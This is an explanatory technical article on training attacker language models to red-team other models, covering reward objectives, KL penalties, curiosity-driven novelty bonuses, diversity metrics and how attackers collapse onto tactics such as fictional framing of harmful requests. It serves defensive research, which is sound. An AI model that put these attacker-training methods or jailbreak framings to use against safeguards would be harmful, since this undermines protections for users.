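# Novelty bonuses in curiosity-driven automated red-teaming of language models

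## How one language model is trained to find another's failures

Red-teaming a language model means writing prompts meant to draw out insults, private data, dangerous instructions or other output its developers do not want, so that they can repair the model before the public uses it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the United States military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. People were the first to red-team language models, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks from one such effort at the AI company Anthropic. Because human testers are slow and expensive and miss some failures, researchers have tried having a second language model, called the attacker, write prompts for the model under test, called the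 target.

The idea of training an attacker by trial and error goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), work done mostly at DeepMind. The attacker generates prompts, the target replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the attacker started as the same underlying model. When the team simply asked that model for a list of questions, the half a million it generated drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. To raise that share, the team tried several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever was rewarded more. The share rose a good deal, but the most successful attacker settled largely on one pattern of question.

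### One training step

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) introduces curiosity-driven red-teaming (CRT), which adds a novelty reward to this loop. Its set-up also illustrates the loop itself.

A step starts with a seed text for the attacker to continue. In one task, the seed is the first four words of a film review. In another, it is a numbered list of three everyday instructions from a public dataset, with a blank fourth line. The attacker adds a few words to the review, or writes the fourth instruction, and the result goes to the target as a prompt. A third model, the safety classifier, reads the target's answer and estimates the probability that it is toxic. That estimate is the attacker's success reward.

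The learning algorithm then updates the attacker's parameters. Suppose four prompts score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, an average of 0.3. The update makes the words of the fourth prompt slightly more probable and the words of the other three slightly less probable. Hong and colleagues repeated the cycle until each attacker had produced 100,000 prompts in the film-review task and 40,000 in the instruction task. The target's parameters stay fixed throughout. The algorithm learns only from the target's answers, so the method can also test a model whose parameters the tester cannot access.

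In symbols, training looks for the attacker π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ R(y) − β · KL( π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z) ) ], where z ~ D, x ~ π(·|z), y ~ p(·|x)

Here z is a seed text drawn from a dataset D, and x is a prompt drawn from π(·|z), the attacker's probability distribution over prompts given that seed. The target model p responds with y, which the classifier scores as R(y). E is the average over all these draws. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the attacker from before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(x|z) / π_ref(x|z)] over the prompts the attacker writes. It is zero if the attacker still behaves like its starting model, and it grows as the attacker shifts probability towards prompts the starting model would rarely produce. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

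Perez and colleagues added this KL penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward prompt. Hong and colleagues describe it as a way to keep the prompts close to natural language. This matters because a classifier can mistakenly give nonsense text a high toxicity score, according to an article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory.

How well the penalty prevents the attacker from collapsing onto a single prompt depends on its weight, β. Suppose the starting model would write a certain prompt once in a trillion attempts. An attacker that writes this prompt every time has a divergence of ln(10¹²), or about 27.6. At the weight Hong and colleagues used, 0.001, the penalty is only 0.028, against a success reward of up to 1, so it does little to discourage total collapse. A much larger β would discourage it more, but would also hold the attacker back from unusual prompts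 that happen to work. (Perez and colleagues used a weight between 0.3 and 0.4, but scaled the reward differently, so the two settings are not directly comparable.) The success term doesn't take earlier prompts into account, so the thousandth copy of a successful prompt receives the same reward as the first.

### Success, diversity and coverage

Even when its prompts succeed, a tester needs to find many different failures because, as Perez and colleagues point out, an outside adversary needs only one attack to work, while the developers have to defend against all of them. Developers use failing prompts to decide which passages to delete from the training data, which phrases to block, or what to train the target on next, and fixing one known failure may leave others unfixed. Likewise, if no prompt draws out harm, Perez and colleagues count that as evidence of low risk on the kinds of prompt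 tested, which doesn't establish that the model is safe in general.

If an attacker writes ten rewordings of one question and the target answers each with an insult, the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts whose answers the classifier counts as failures, is 100%. Diversity, meaning how different the prompts are from one another, is close to zero. Coverage is the share of all failure-causing prompts that the attacker has found. If the target has exactly fifty separate weaknesses, this attacker has found one. A second attacker that writes ten prompts on unrelated subjects and succeeds with four, each through a different weakness, has a success rate of only 40% but has found four times as many weaknesses.

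A diverse set of successful prompts can still miss most of the target model's weaknesses. If the model has fifty weaknesses, ten successful prompts with nothing in common would get the highest possible score on any diversity measure but reach only ten of them. Ten prompts on different subjects might also all rely on the same trick of phrasing, in which case a single fix could stop them all.

Nobody has a complete list of the prompts that would make a real target model fail, so red-teaming studies measure the diversity of the prompts they find and infer coverage from it. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of measure used in machine learning. Some compare a sample with a reference collection and so report coverage of that collection, while others measure only the variety within the sample. Hong and colleagues also infer coverage from diversity, although they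 concede that a small set of dissimilar prompts can be diverse without spanning all the prompts that work.

The success rate also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Hong and colleagues count an answer as toxic if the classifier's probability reaches a threshold, and they report results over a range of thresholds because the choice of threshold is arbitrary. Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. Missed harms are a bigger problem than false alarms, because a person can check false alarms, but the red-team model is never rewarded for finding a harm the classifier misses. For example, a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation.

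### Measuring diversity

Self-BLEU is the oldest of the three measures relevant here. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text generators, to detect generators that keep producing the same few sentences. They adapted it from BLEU, a score originally for machine translation, which counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that one text shares with another. For example, it would count the n-grams shared by two harmless questions, "What is the best way to bake bread at home" and "What is the best way to grow basil at home".

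| Length of run | Runs in the first question | Also in the second | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 2 words | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 words | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 words | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |

In its usual form BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.58. (A further factor marks down texts shorter than the ones they are compared with; these two are equally long.) Self-BLEU applies this to a whole set S of N texts, scoring each text against all the others and taking the average:

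Self-BLEU(S) = (1/N) · Σᵢ BLEU(sᵢ, S without sᵢ)

A high Self-BLEU score means the set of texts is repetitive. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of texts, so studies tend to use samples. Perez and colleagues compared each prompt with 1,000 others and kept the highest match. Hong and colleagues drew 100 subsets of 100 prompts from those that had succeeded, averaged over the subsets, and reported one minus Self-BLEU, so that a higher number means more diversity. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

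A third question, "How do I make a loaf in my own kitchen?", means nearly the same thing as the bread question but shares no words with it. By n-gram overlap, the bread question is therefore closer to the basil question than to this one.

Embedding similarity is an attempt to get at meaning instead. An encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, assigns each prompt a vector φ(x), and the similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

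cos(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) / ( ‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖ )

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, though real encoders use hundreds of numbers per vector. The mean embedding similarity of a set of prompts is the average over all pairs. Cosine similarity serves as a proxy for similarity in meaning because similar sentences tend to get high cosines, but it misses any differences that the encoder doesn't capture.

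The average dissimilarity also rises less with each doubling of a set's variety. If a large set falls into equal groups, identical within each group and completely different between them, the average dissimilarity of two random draws is 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight. Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to avoid this, borrowing from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. The Vendi scores of the same three sets are 2, 4 and 8.

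To compute it, put the pairwise similarities of n items into an n × n table K, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ. These are n numbers, none negative, that add up to 1, and each says roughly how much of the set lies along one independent direction of variation. (The similarity function has to be of a kind that guarantees this, called positive semidefinite; the cosine is.) The score is the exponential of their entropy:

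Vendi = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Ten identical prompts give one eigenvalue of 1 and nine of 0, for a score of 1. Ten prompts with no similarity give ten eigenvalues of 0.1, for a score of 10. Ten paraphrases whose cosines are all 0.9 score about 1.65, which fits the intuition that the attacker has found little more than one distinct prompt. How literally the score can be read as an "effective number" depends on the similarity function. If the encoder gives even unrelated questions a cosine of 0.5, perhaps because they are all short English questions, ten unrelated prompts score 5.3 instead of 10.

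Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They split diversity into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the items spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the categories lie). For example, an attacker with 990 prompts of one kind and a single prompt of each of ten other kinds has some variety but hardly any balance. They built sets of 10,000 items in which one of these properties rose in five steps, then checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. No measure responded to only one property. Mean pairwise distance, the counterpart of mean embedding similarity, did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the true order fell to roughly half on Wikipedia sentences, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 on those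 sentences, and Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as a network, did best with 0.88.

Individual results changed when the team switched encoders, and encyclopedia sentences are very different from attack prompts, so the exact ranking may not hold for those prompts. The warning about averages probably still applies to much of the red-teaming literature, including the embedding scores that Hong and colleagues report.

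### Curiosity as a reward

Reinforcement learning researchers faced the problem of repetitive agents long before anyone applied the method to prompts. An agent in a maze or a video game may go a very long time without earning a reward, and once it finds one, it has little reason to explore further. One remedy is to give it a bonus for reaching states it has rarely seen. In the simplest version, which *RLeXplore* (2024) describes, the bonus is inversely proportional to the number of visits, so if the first visit earns 1, the second earns a half and the hundredth a hundredth. Plain counting fails in games where the agent sees images, because hardly any screen recurs exactly. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore replaced the count with a "pseudo-count" derived from a statistical model of the states. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven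 Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, instead rewarded the agent for its errors in predicting the effects of its actions, and tested this in VizDoom and Super Mario Bros. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then ran agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, with surprisingly good results, but found that prediction-based rewards have limits where outcomes are random. Pulkit Agrawal, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, is also the senior author of the CRT paper, which applies the idea to text. There, prompts replace states, and because prompts also seldom repeat exactly, the bonus depends on a prompt's similarity to earlier ones instead of a count. The attacker's "curiosity" is a number added to its reward, and Zhang-Wei Hong, the CRT paper's lead author, told MIT CSAIL that reproducing an old prompt "will not generate any curiosity."

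## Training records of attackers rewarded only for success

Perez and colleagues published the earliest record of attackers' questions becoming less varied under a success reward. They trained three attackers by reinforcement learning, each with a different weight α on the KL penalty in the training loss. The reward had weight 1 − α, so lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 both weakened the penalty for departing from the starting model and strengthened the reward. The team had already specialised that starting model somewhat by fine-tuning it on questions that drew offensive replies. The table compares the three attackers with the fine-tuned model, the original model, and questions that paid workers wrote to provoke chatbots.

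| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (0 to 100) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Attacker, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Attacker, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Attacker, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At a weight of 0.4, the attacker drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human testers did, and its questions were almost as varied as theirs. Lowering the weight to 0.35 doubled the success rate, but Self-BLEU rose from 51.8 to 79.3 and the share of distinct three-word sequences fell by almost half. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". These figures probably understate the repetition, because the team discarded exact copies and kept sampling until it had enough unique questions.

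The target was a 2022 chatbot that has long been superseded. The team trained only one attacker at each weight, so it's hard to say how much of each jump was due to chance. The direction is clearer, since all four of the team's diversity measures ranked the methods in the same order.

### What the objective favours in the limit

The basic objective, success reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution, which shows why a weak penalty permits so much repetition. Hold the seed text fixed and write r(x) for the average success reward of prompt x over the target's possible answers. The task is to choose the probabilities π(x) that maximise

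Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β Σₓ π(x) log[ π(x) / π_ref(x) ], subject to Σₓ π(x) = 1

Add the constraint with a multiplier λ, differentiate with respect to the probability of one prompt, and set the result to zero:

r(x) − β ( log[ π(x) / π_ref(x) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(x) and collecting everything that doesn't depend on x into a constant Z gives

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this short proof. The best attacker is therefore the starting model with each prompt's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. For two prompts a and b, Z cancels:

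π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )

If the starting model would write two prompts equally often, and their average rewards are 0.80 and 0.79, the gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the first by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at the weight Hong and colleagues used (β = 0.001). An attacker choosing only between these two would write the second four or five times in 100,000 attempts, even though it works almost as well. A classifier's scores are unlikely to be accurate to 0.01, so error alone could determine which prompt the attacker writes almost every time. At β = 0.1, the same gap would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

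There is some disagreement about whether such lopsided odds amount to collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output that the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but a tester who draws a finite number of prompts will never see most of the ones whose odds have shrunk by a factor of 22,000 or more. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the practical problem. It argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL term only opposes this pressure, so avoiding collapse depends on tuning β carefully. The formula supports this argument, since all the probability moves to the prompts with the highest reward as β shrinks towards zero.

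Prompts with exactly equal rewards keep the relative proportions they had in the starting model, because the exponential factor cancels. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each prompt always gets the same result, the optimum with a small β is close to the starting model with its failures removed. That distribution might still be quite varied.

Training may not reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a pass-or-fail reward with a KL term on simple bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. For all eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, fell towards 0. Other bigram models stayed much closer to the intended distribution, so the models' simplicity did not force the loss of variety.

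The formula describes a limit, and an actual training run can produce an attacker that is more or less varied than that. A run that stops early may leave the attacker more varied. But the algorithm learns only from prompts the attacker happens to write, so a few early successes can dominate training before the attacker tries equally good alternatives. Hong and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning keeps strengthening the few effective prompts it has found, and that neither the reward nor the KL penalty encourages the attacker to look for new ones. *Active Attacks* gives a similar explanation and proposes another remedy, which is to periodically train the target to resist the attacks found so far so that old prompts no longer earn a reward.

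### Collapse in attackers trained in 2026

Current attackers are much more capable than the one from 2022, but they still narrow. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe AdvGRPO, a system from Microsoft that trains an attacker and can train the target alongside it. Its learning algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the attacker writes several prompts for the same harmful request and the algorithm compares them with one another. Each prompt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

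Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / sd(r)

The update makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely. Under a pass-or-fail reward, if one prompt out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight succeed, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

Training against GPT-4.1 raised the single-message success rate of a 14-billion-parameter attacker from 23.3% to 79.1% on requests it hadn't trained on. Its output also became less random, and almost all the samples the team read presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

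Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained three versions of the attacker for 200 steps each, two of them with techniques meant to keep its word choice from becoming too predictable. An entropy bonus lowered Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.30 and raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34, but it also lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. The other technique, which rebalances the updates that raise and lower entropy, reduced Self-BLEU only to 0.38 and barely changed the success rate or embedding distance. After reading the attacks, the team concluded that neither technique had restored much variety. With the entropy bonus, some professional settings replaced the fictional ones, but the attacker still placed each request in a harmless-looking scenario.

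This is weaker evidence of collapse than it first appears, because the comparison has no untrained attacker in it and so doesn't measure how much training reduced diversity. The reward also included a second score, with half the weight, for prompts that were coherent, stayed on the request and followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions. Rewarding the attacker for following a given strategy might itself discourage variety. After the target was trained against these narrow attacks, about a quarter of a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet still worked on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrowness of the attacks limited what the target could learn.

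Two preprints of November 2026 by Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, supply the missing baseline and simplify the reward. In the first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava trained Qwen2.5-14B to attack Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model. Both are open models and much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026. The harmful requests, "behaviours" in the benchmark's terminology, came from the public benchmark AdvBench. The attacker received the request and a note that this was an authorised safety evaluation, but no suggested strategy.

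At each iteration the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 requests, the target answered, and a safety classifier marked each answer as a success or a failure, which was the attacker's only reward. After every second attacker update, the target had a short round of training to prefer refusals over the harmful answers it had just given. Tava ran this co-training with three random seeds, each for 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

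To measure diversity, Tava had each version of the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 separate requests and compared their spread with the untrained attacker's. If d_b(u) is the average cosine distance (1 minus the embedding similarity) between prompts for request b after update u, then

spread retained = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

A value of 1 means the attacker's prompts for a given request vary as much as they did before training. The comparison is within each request, so an attacker can't score well just by receiving varied requests.

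At the final check, the three attackers retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of the original spread. By then, the first prompt succeeded on 85% of requests in one run, up from 4%, and on 58% and 77% in the others, up from zero. Tava measured success against the original target, so the rise reflects changes in the attackers, not in the target's defences.

The spread did not fall steadily. In one run it rose to 1.41 after the first update and was still at 1.08 after eight, so a researcher who stopped there would have found no narrowing. It later fell to 0.66, rose to 0.83 and fell again. In another run, the spread rose to 1.66 after the second update.

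The attacker also didn't collapse into repeating a single prompt. The share of near-duplicates, which Tava defined by an embedding similarity above 0.95, rose from 0% to 4.5% at first to only 13% to 21% at the end. Tactics changed more. An automated labeller sorted successful prompts into seven broad families, and across the three runs the share that used a hypothetical or fictional framing rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The runs ended differently, with this family making up 79% of successes in one but only 32% in another, where three other families remained common.

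Two features of the study make the decline look somewhat larger or more certain than it is. First, the prompts grew longer, to about double their original length in two of the runs, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Second, Tava decided to end training after seeing that all three runs had fallen clearly below 0.75, the threshold set in advance for a reduction in diversity. Stopping then can favour a low reading, although a fresh set of prompts from the final attackers gave nearly the same values as the previous set.

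### Where the narrowing begins

The first study changed the attacker and the target together, so it couldn't separate their effects. The second preprint, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared three versions of the training: co-training as before, the same training with the target frozen, and co-training with the attacker's learning rate halved.

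| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread retained, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Spread retained, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Iteration 24, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Successful prompts, iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful prompts, iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker with a frozen target narrowed earlier than the co-trained one, falling below 0.75 at iteration 10 rather than iteration 16, and by iteration 24 the two were close together. This suggests that the attacker did not narrow because the target was learning to block its other options. Updating the target seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. This result is a reason for caution about the approach in *Active Attacks*, but it doesn't refute it, because Tava's updates to the target were small, at about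 12 optimisation steps each. They may not have changed the target enough to make old tactics useless, and attacks on it still succeeded more than half the time late in training.

The attacker with the lower learning rate kept more of its spread, but it also took longer to learn to attack. At checkpoints where 40% to 60% of prompts succeeded, Tava found that this attacker had kept about 0.71 to 0.75 of its spread, compared with 0.87 to 0.93 for the co-trained one. A lower learning rate may therefore delay the loss of diversity more than it reduces that loss at a given level of success, though the comparison rests on only one to four checkpoints per version in each success range.

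Tava ran each version only once, which matters most for the early differences. The co-trained and frozen-target runs had identical settings until the target received its first update after the second iteration, but by then their retained spread already differed, at 0.915 and 1.074. In their first updates, the average divergence from the starting model was about 2 in one run and 192 in the other. Some of the large gap at iteration 12 could therefore be luck, but probably not all of it, since the four co-trained runs across both studies had values between 0.70 and 0.89 at that point, compared with 0.496 for the frozen-target run. Tava's written plan included the two main readings up to iteration 12. Everything after that, along with the analyses of causes below, was exploratory.

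The success reward is the most likely source of the narrowing. Tava took the 72 attacker updates from the first study and compared the successful prompts for each request with all the valid prompts for it. The successful prompts were closer together in all 72 comparisons. In the first three updates of each run, before training had much effect, their average distance was 73% to 87% of the full pool's. A random subset would have about the same average distance as the pool, so the difference isn't just a result of having fewer prompts. However, the 72 comparisons are far from independent, because they come from only three runs and successive versions of an attacker resemble each other.

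An attacker that learns from its successes therefore learns from a narrower set of attacks than it wrote. This may not explain the whole decline. If training had only removed the untrained attacker's failures, as in the ideal pass-or-fail case, the expected retained spread would be about 0.73 to 0.87. The three runs ended at 0.60 to 0.64. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different requests, but it is consistent with repeated updates compounding the initial selection.

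New prompts were also more likely to succeed if they resembled earlier successes. For each new prompt, Tava found the most similar prompt for the same request from the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, new prompts whose closest match had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others, in all three versions. The advantage was 10 to 14 points over the second half of training and didn't shrink noticeably after an update to the target, so staying close to an earlier success remained a good strategy.

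A similar advantage helped a single formula take over. The most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of the co-trained attacker's prompts between iterations 7 and 11, but in 83% to 88% over the last four iterations. Over the last six iterations, prompts with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the rest 52%. The attacker had nearly abandoned alternatives that still worked about half the time. For a tester who wants to find many weaknesses, a ten-point advantage in success rate does not make up for that loss of variety.

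The formula for the optimum shows how such a small edge could have such a large effect. Tava used a KL weight of 0.005, so a gap of 0.10 in average reward would multiply the odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The formula doesn't apply exactly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but dividing by a standard deviation of at most 0.5 makes the gap larger.

Tava also tested more mundane explanations for the narrowing. The training procedure used at most 512 prompts per update, but it chose them at random, and they were about as diverse as the full set. A few updates moved the attacker unusually far, but the run at half the learning rate had no large jumps through iteration 19 and still narrowed. Groups with a single success, which GRPO weights heavily, supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates of the earlier runs. That might have made the attacker settle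 on a few lucky tactics, but these groups' share fell to between 2% and 8% by the end, while the narrowing continued.

The rewards have not been shown to cause the repetition. Tava didn't record how each update changed the probability of particular prompts, which would have tested the link directly. One result also fits this explanation poorly. If the attacker simply imitated its successes, a family of tactics with an unusually large share of them should become more common in the next iteration. This correlation was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01), though it was higher in the three later ones (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). The families are broad and the labels automatic, which may hide a finer pattern.

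It's also unclear why the favoured prompts succeeded. They may have exploited a real weakness in the target, or the attacker may have been converging on a flaw in the scoring, because the classifier was too ready to count answers as harmful. Tava relied on one classifier and had no person check its decisions. No version included a novelty reward, so the experiments show narrowing without one but can't show how much one would have helped.

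### Similar attacks in different words

The extent of the narrowing depends on the measure. In the second study, the average embedding distance between the co-trained attacker's prompts for the same request fell from 0.211 to 0.109. The same-request distance fell to 0.108 with the frozen target and to 0.151 with the lower learning rate. Prompts for different requests also converged in the co-trained run, where their average distance fell from 0.232 to 0.136. By the end, they were more alike on average than prompts for the same request had been before training.

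Tava also compared the three-word sequences in the first 120 words of each pair of prompts, using the Jaccard distance:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (sequences in both prompts) / (distinct sequences in either prompt)

This distance was 0.95 after the first iteration, so two prompts for the same request shared only about 5% of their three-word sequences. It then stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times that value at every iteration in every version, so by this measure the attackers' prompts remained about as varied as they were after the first iteration.

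The two results are compatible because an attacker can tell the same kind of story in new words each time. The measure could hardly have risen from 0.95, but it could have fallen a long way and didn't. Even the shared four-word opening barely affects it. Four words contain two three-word sequences, so two 50-word prompts with only that opening in common share 2 of 94 distinct sequences, or about 2%.

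This suggests that a novelty reward based on this kind of n-gram overlap would have missed most of the change, though Tava didn't test this. It would have rewarded the attacker almost as much for its hundredth variation on a fictional scenario as for its first. The inference applies less directly to CRT, whose Self-BLEU reward compares each prompt with the whole history. A phrase counts as repeated if it appears in any earlier prompt, so a stock opening should reduce the attacker's reward more, but a familiar tactic in different words would still count as new.

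A reward based on embeddings would have had a stronger signal here, because the embedding distances fell. However, Tava used only one encoder, and part of the fall came from longer prompts. The AdvGRPO experiment also gives a reason not to rely on embeddings alone. Its entropy bonus improved both Self-BLEU and embedding distance, but the people who read the attacks found that the underlying strategy was much the same.

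## How the novelty reward works, and where the mathematics predicts trouble

Curiosity-driven red-teaming keeps the success reward and the KL penalty of the basic objective and adds three terms that favour variety. In the instruction task, where the attacker's prompts should look like requests a real user might type, Hong and colleagues also penalise gibberish. Training then looks for the attacker π that maximises

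E[ R(y) − β · KL( π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z) ) − λ_E · log π(x|z) + λ_B · B_BLEU(x) + λ_C · B_cos(x) + G(x) ]

| Term | What it is | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| R(y) | The classifier's probability that the answer is toxic | 1 |
| KL | Divergence from the starting model | β = 0.001 |
| −log π(x\|z) | Entropy bonus, larger for prompts with a low current probability | λ_E = 0.01 |
| B_BLEU(x) | N-gram overlap with the history, with a minus sign | λ_B = 1.0 |
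| B_cos(x) | Embedding similarity to the history, with a minus sign | λ_C = 1.0 |
| G(x) | Probability that the prompt is gibberish, with a minus sign (instruction task only) | 1 |

The history contains every prompt the attacker has written since training began, including those that failed. The two novelty terms penalize resemblance to these earlier prompts. A prompt that has nothing in common with them receives no penalty, and a close copy loses up to 1 on each term.

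Because the reward terms are added together, the attacker earns novelty reward even if the prompt fails. Suppose a familiar prompt has a success score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 on both measures. Ignoring the small terms, its total reward is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7. An unusual prompt with a success score of 0.1 and similarities of 0.2 gets 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the update favours the prompt that mostly fails. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that novelty can dominate the objective if its weight is too high, and that the right weight may depend on the model and the task. However, they used the same weights throughout. They suggest switching to EIPO, a learning algorithm that two of them helped develop, which prioritises the main reward over extras such as novelty.

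### How similar is a prompt to the history?

For the n-gram term, Hong and colleagues add up BLEU scores for runs of different lengths, using the whole history H as the reference:

B_BLEU(x) = − Σₙ BLEUₙ(x, H)

Matching any one earlier prompt is enough to count as overlap, so an exact copy of a prompt in the history gets the maximum overlap, however many other prompts are there. But a long history eventually contains most ordinary short phrases, so even a new idea in plain English will overlap with it a good deal. The attacker can avoid this by writing odd word sequences, which is another reason to penalise gibberish.

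Comparing every new prompt with the whole history also becomes slow. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) re-implemented CRT and several related methods in one codebase. They found the BLEU calculation so slow that they compare each prompt with a random sample of at most three batches of stored prompts, or 768 prompts at their default batch size. In a full history of 50,000, the sample has only a 1.5% chance of including any particular prompt, so it will usually miss a phrase that occurred once. But it will almost always include a phrase that occurs in 1% of the history, so this shortcut still discourages frequent repetition, which matters most.

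The embedding term is harder to pin down. Hong and colleagues print it as

B_cos(x) = − Σ φ(x) · φ(x′) / ( ‖φ(x)‖² ‖φ(x′)‖² ), summed over every x′ in H

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Dividing by the squared lengths instead gives the same result if the encoder produces vectors of length 1, but if both vectors have length 2, it turns a true cosine of 0.8 into 0.2.

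Summing the similarities causes a bigger problem. With 10,000 stored prompts at an average similarity of 0.2, the sum is 2,000, while the success reward never exceeds 1. Yet Hong and colleagues describe both novelty rewards as lying between 0 and 1, and suggest this is why a weight of 1.0 worked best. Their settings also list a reward clipping limit of 10. If that limit applied to the total reward, a literal sum would reach it for nearly every prompt, and the attacker could no longer learn which prompts succeed.

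An average over the history, perhaps with 1 added to make it positive, would fit these details much better. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), whose method *DiveR-CT* builds on CRT, write CRT's reward as an average, but Zheng and colleagues write it as a sum over prompts sampled from the history. The average is the most plausible reading, but some of the criticism of CRT depends on it.

### Entropy has no memory

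The attacker's entropy is the average of −log π(x|z) over its prompts. It is zero if the attacker always writes the same prompt. If the attacker spreads its probability evenly over a million prompts, the entropy is ln(10⁶), or 13.8, and the bonus is 0.138 at CRT's weight.

That bonus is the same whether the million prompts cover unrelated subjects or reword a single question, because the formula contains only their probabilities. It also doesn't depend on what the attacker wrote earlier in training. An attacker that picks at random between two prompts earns about 0.007 every time, even after it has written each of them 20,000 times. The entropy bonus therefore discourages the attacker from becoming predictable, but not from repeating earlier prompts.

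A novelty reward uses a history of what the attacker has already tried. Hong and colleagues distinguish such memory-dependent methods from memory-independent ones, and they tested the distinction by adding the bonus terms one at a time.

### The optimum if the history stood still

Entropy still matters, because it changes how strongly the attacker reacts to small differences in reward. To see how much, freeze the history and the seed text and let r(x) be the average of everything that depends only on the prompt: success, novelty and the gibberish penalty. The task is to choose probabilities that add up to 1 and maximise

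Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β Σₓ π(x) log[ π(x) / π_ref(x) ] − λ_E Σₓ π(x) log π(x)

The same steps as before, with a multiplier μ for the constraint, give

r(x) − β ( log[ π(x) / π_ref(x) ] + 1 ) − λ_E ( log π(x) + 1 ) + μ = 0

The logarithm of π(x) now appears twice, with a combined weight of β + λ_E. Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) = π_ref(x)^( β / (β + λ_E) ) · exp( r(x) / (β + λ_E) ) / Z

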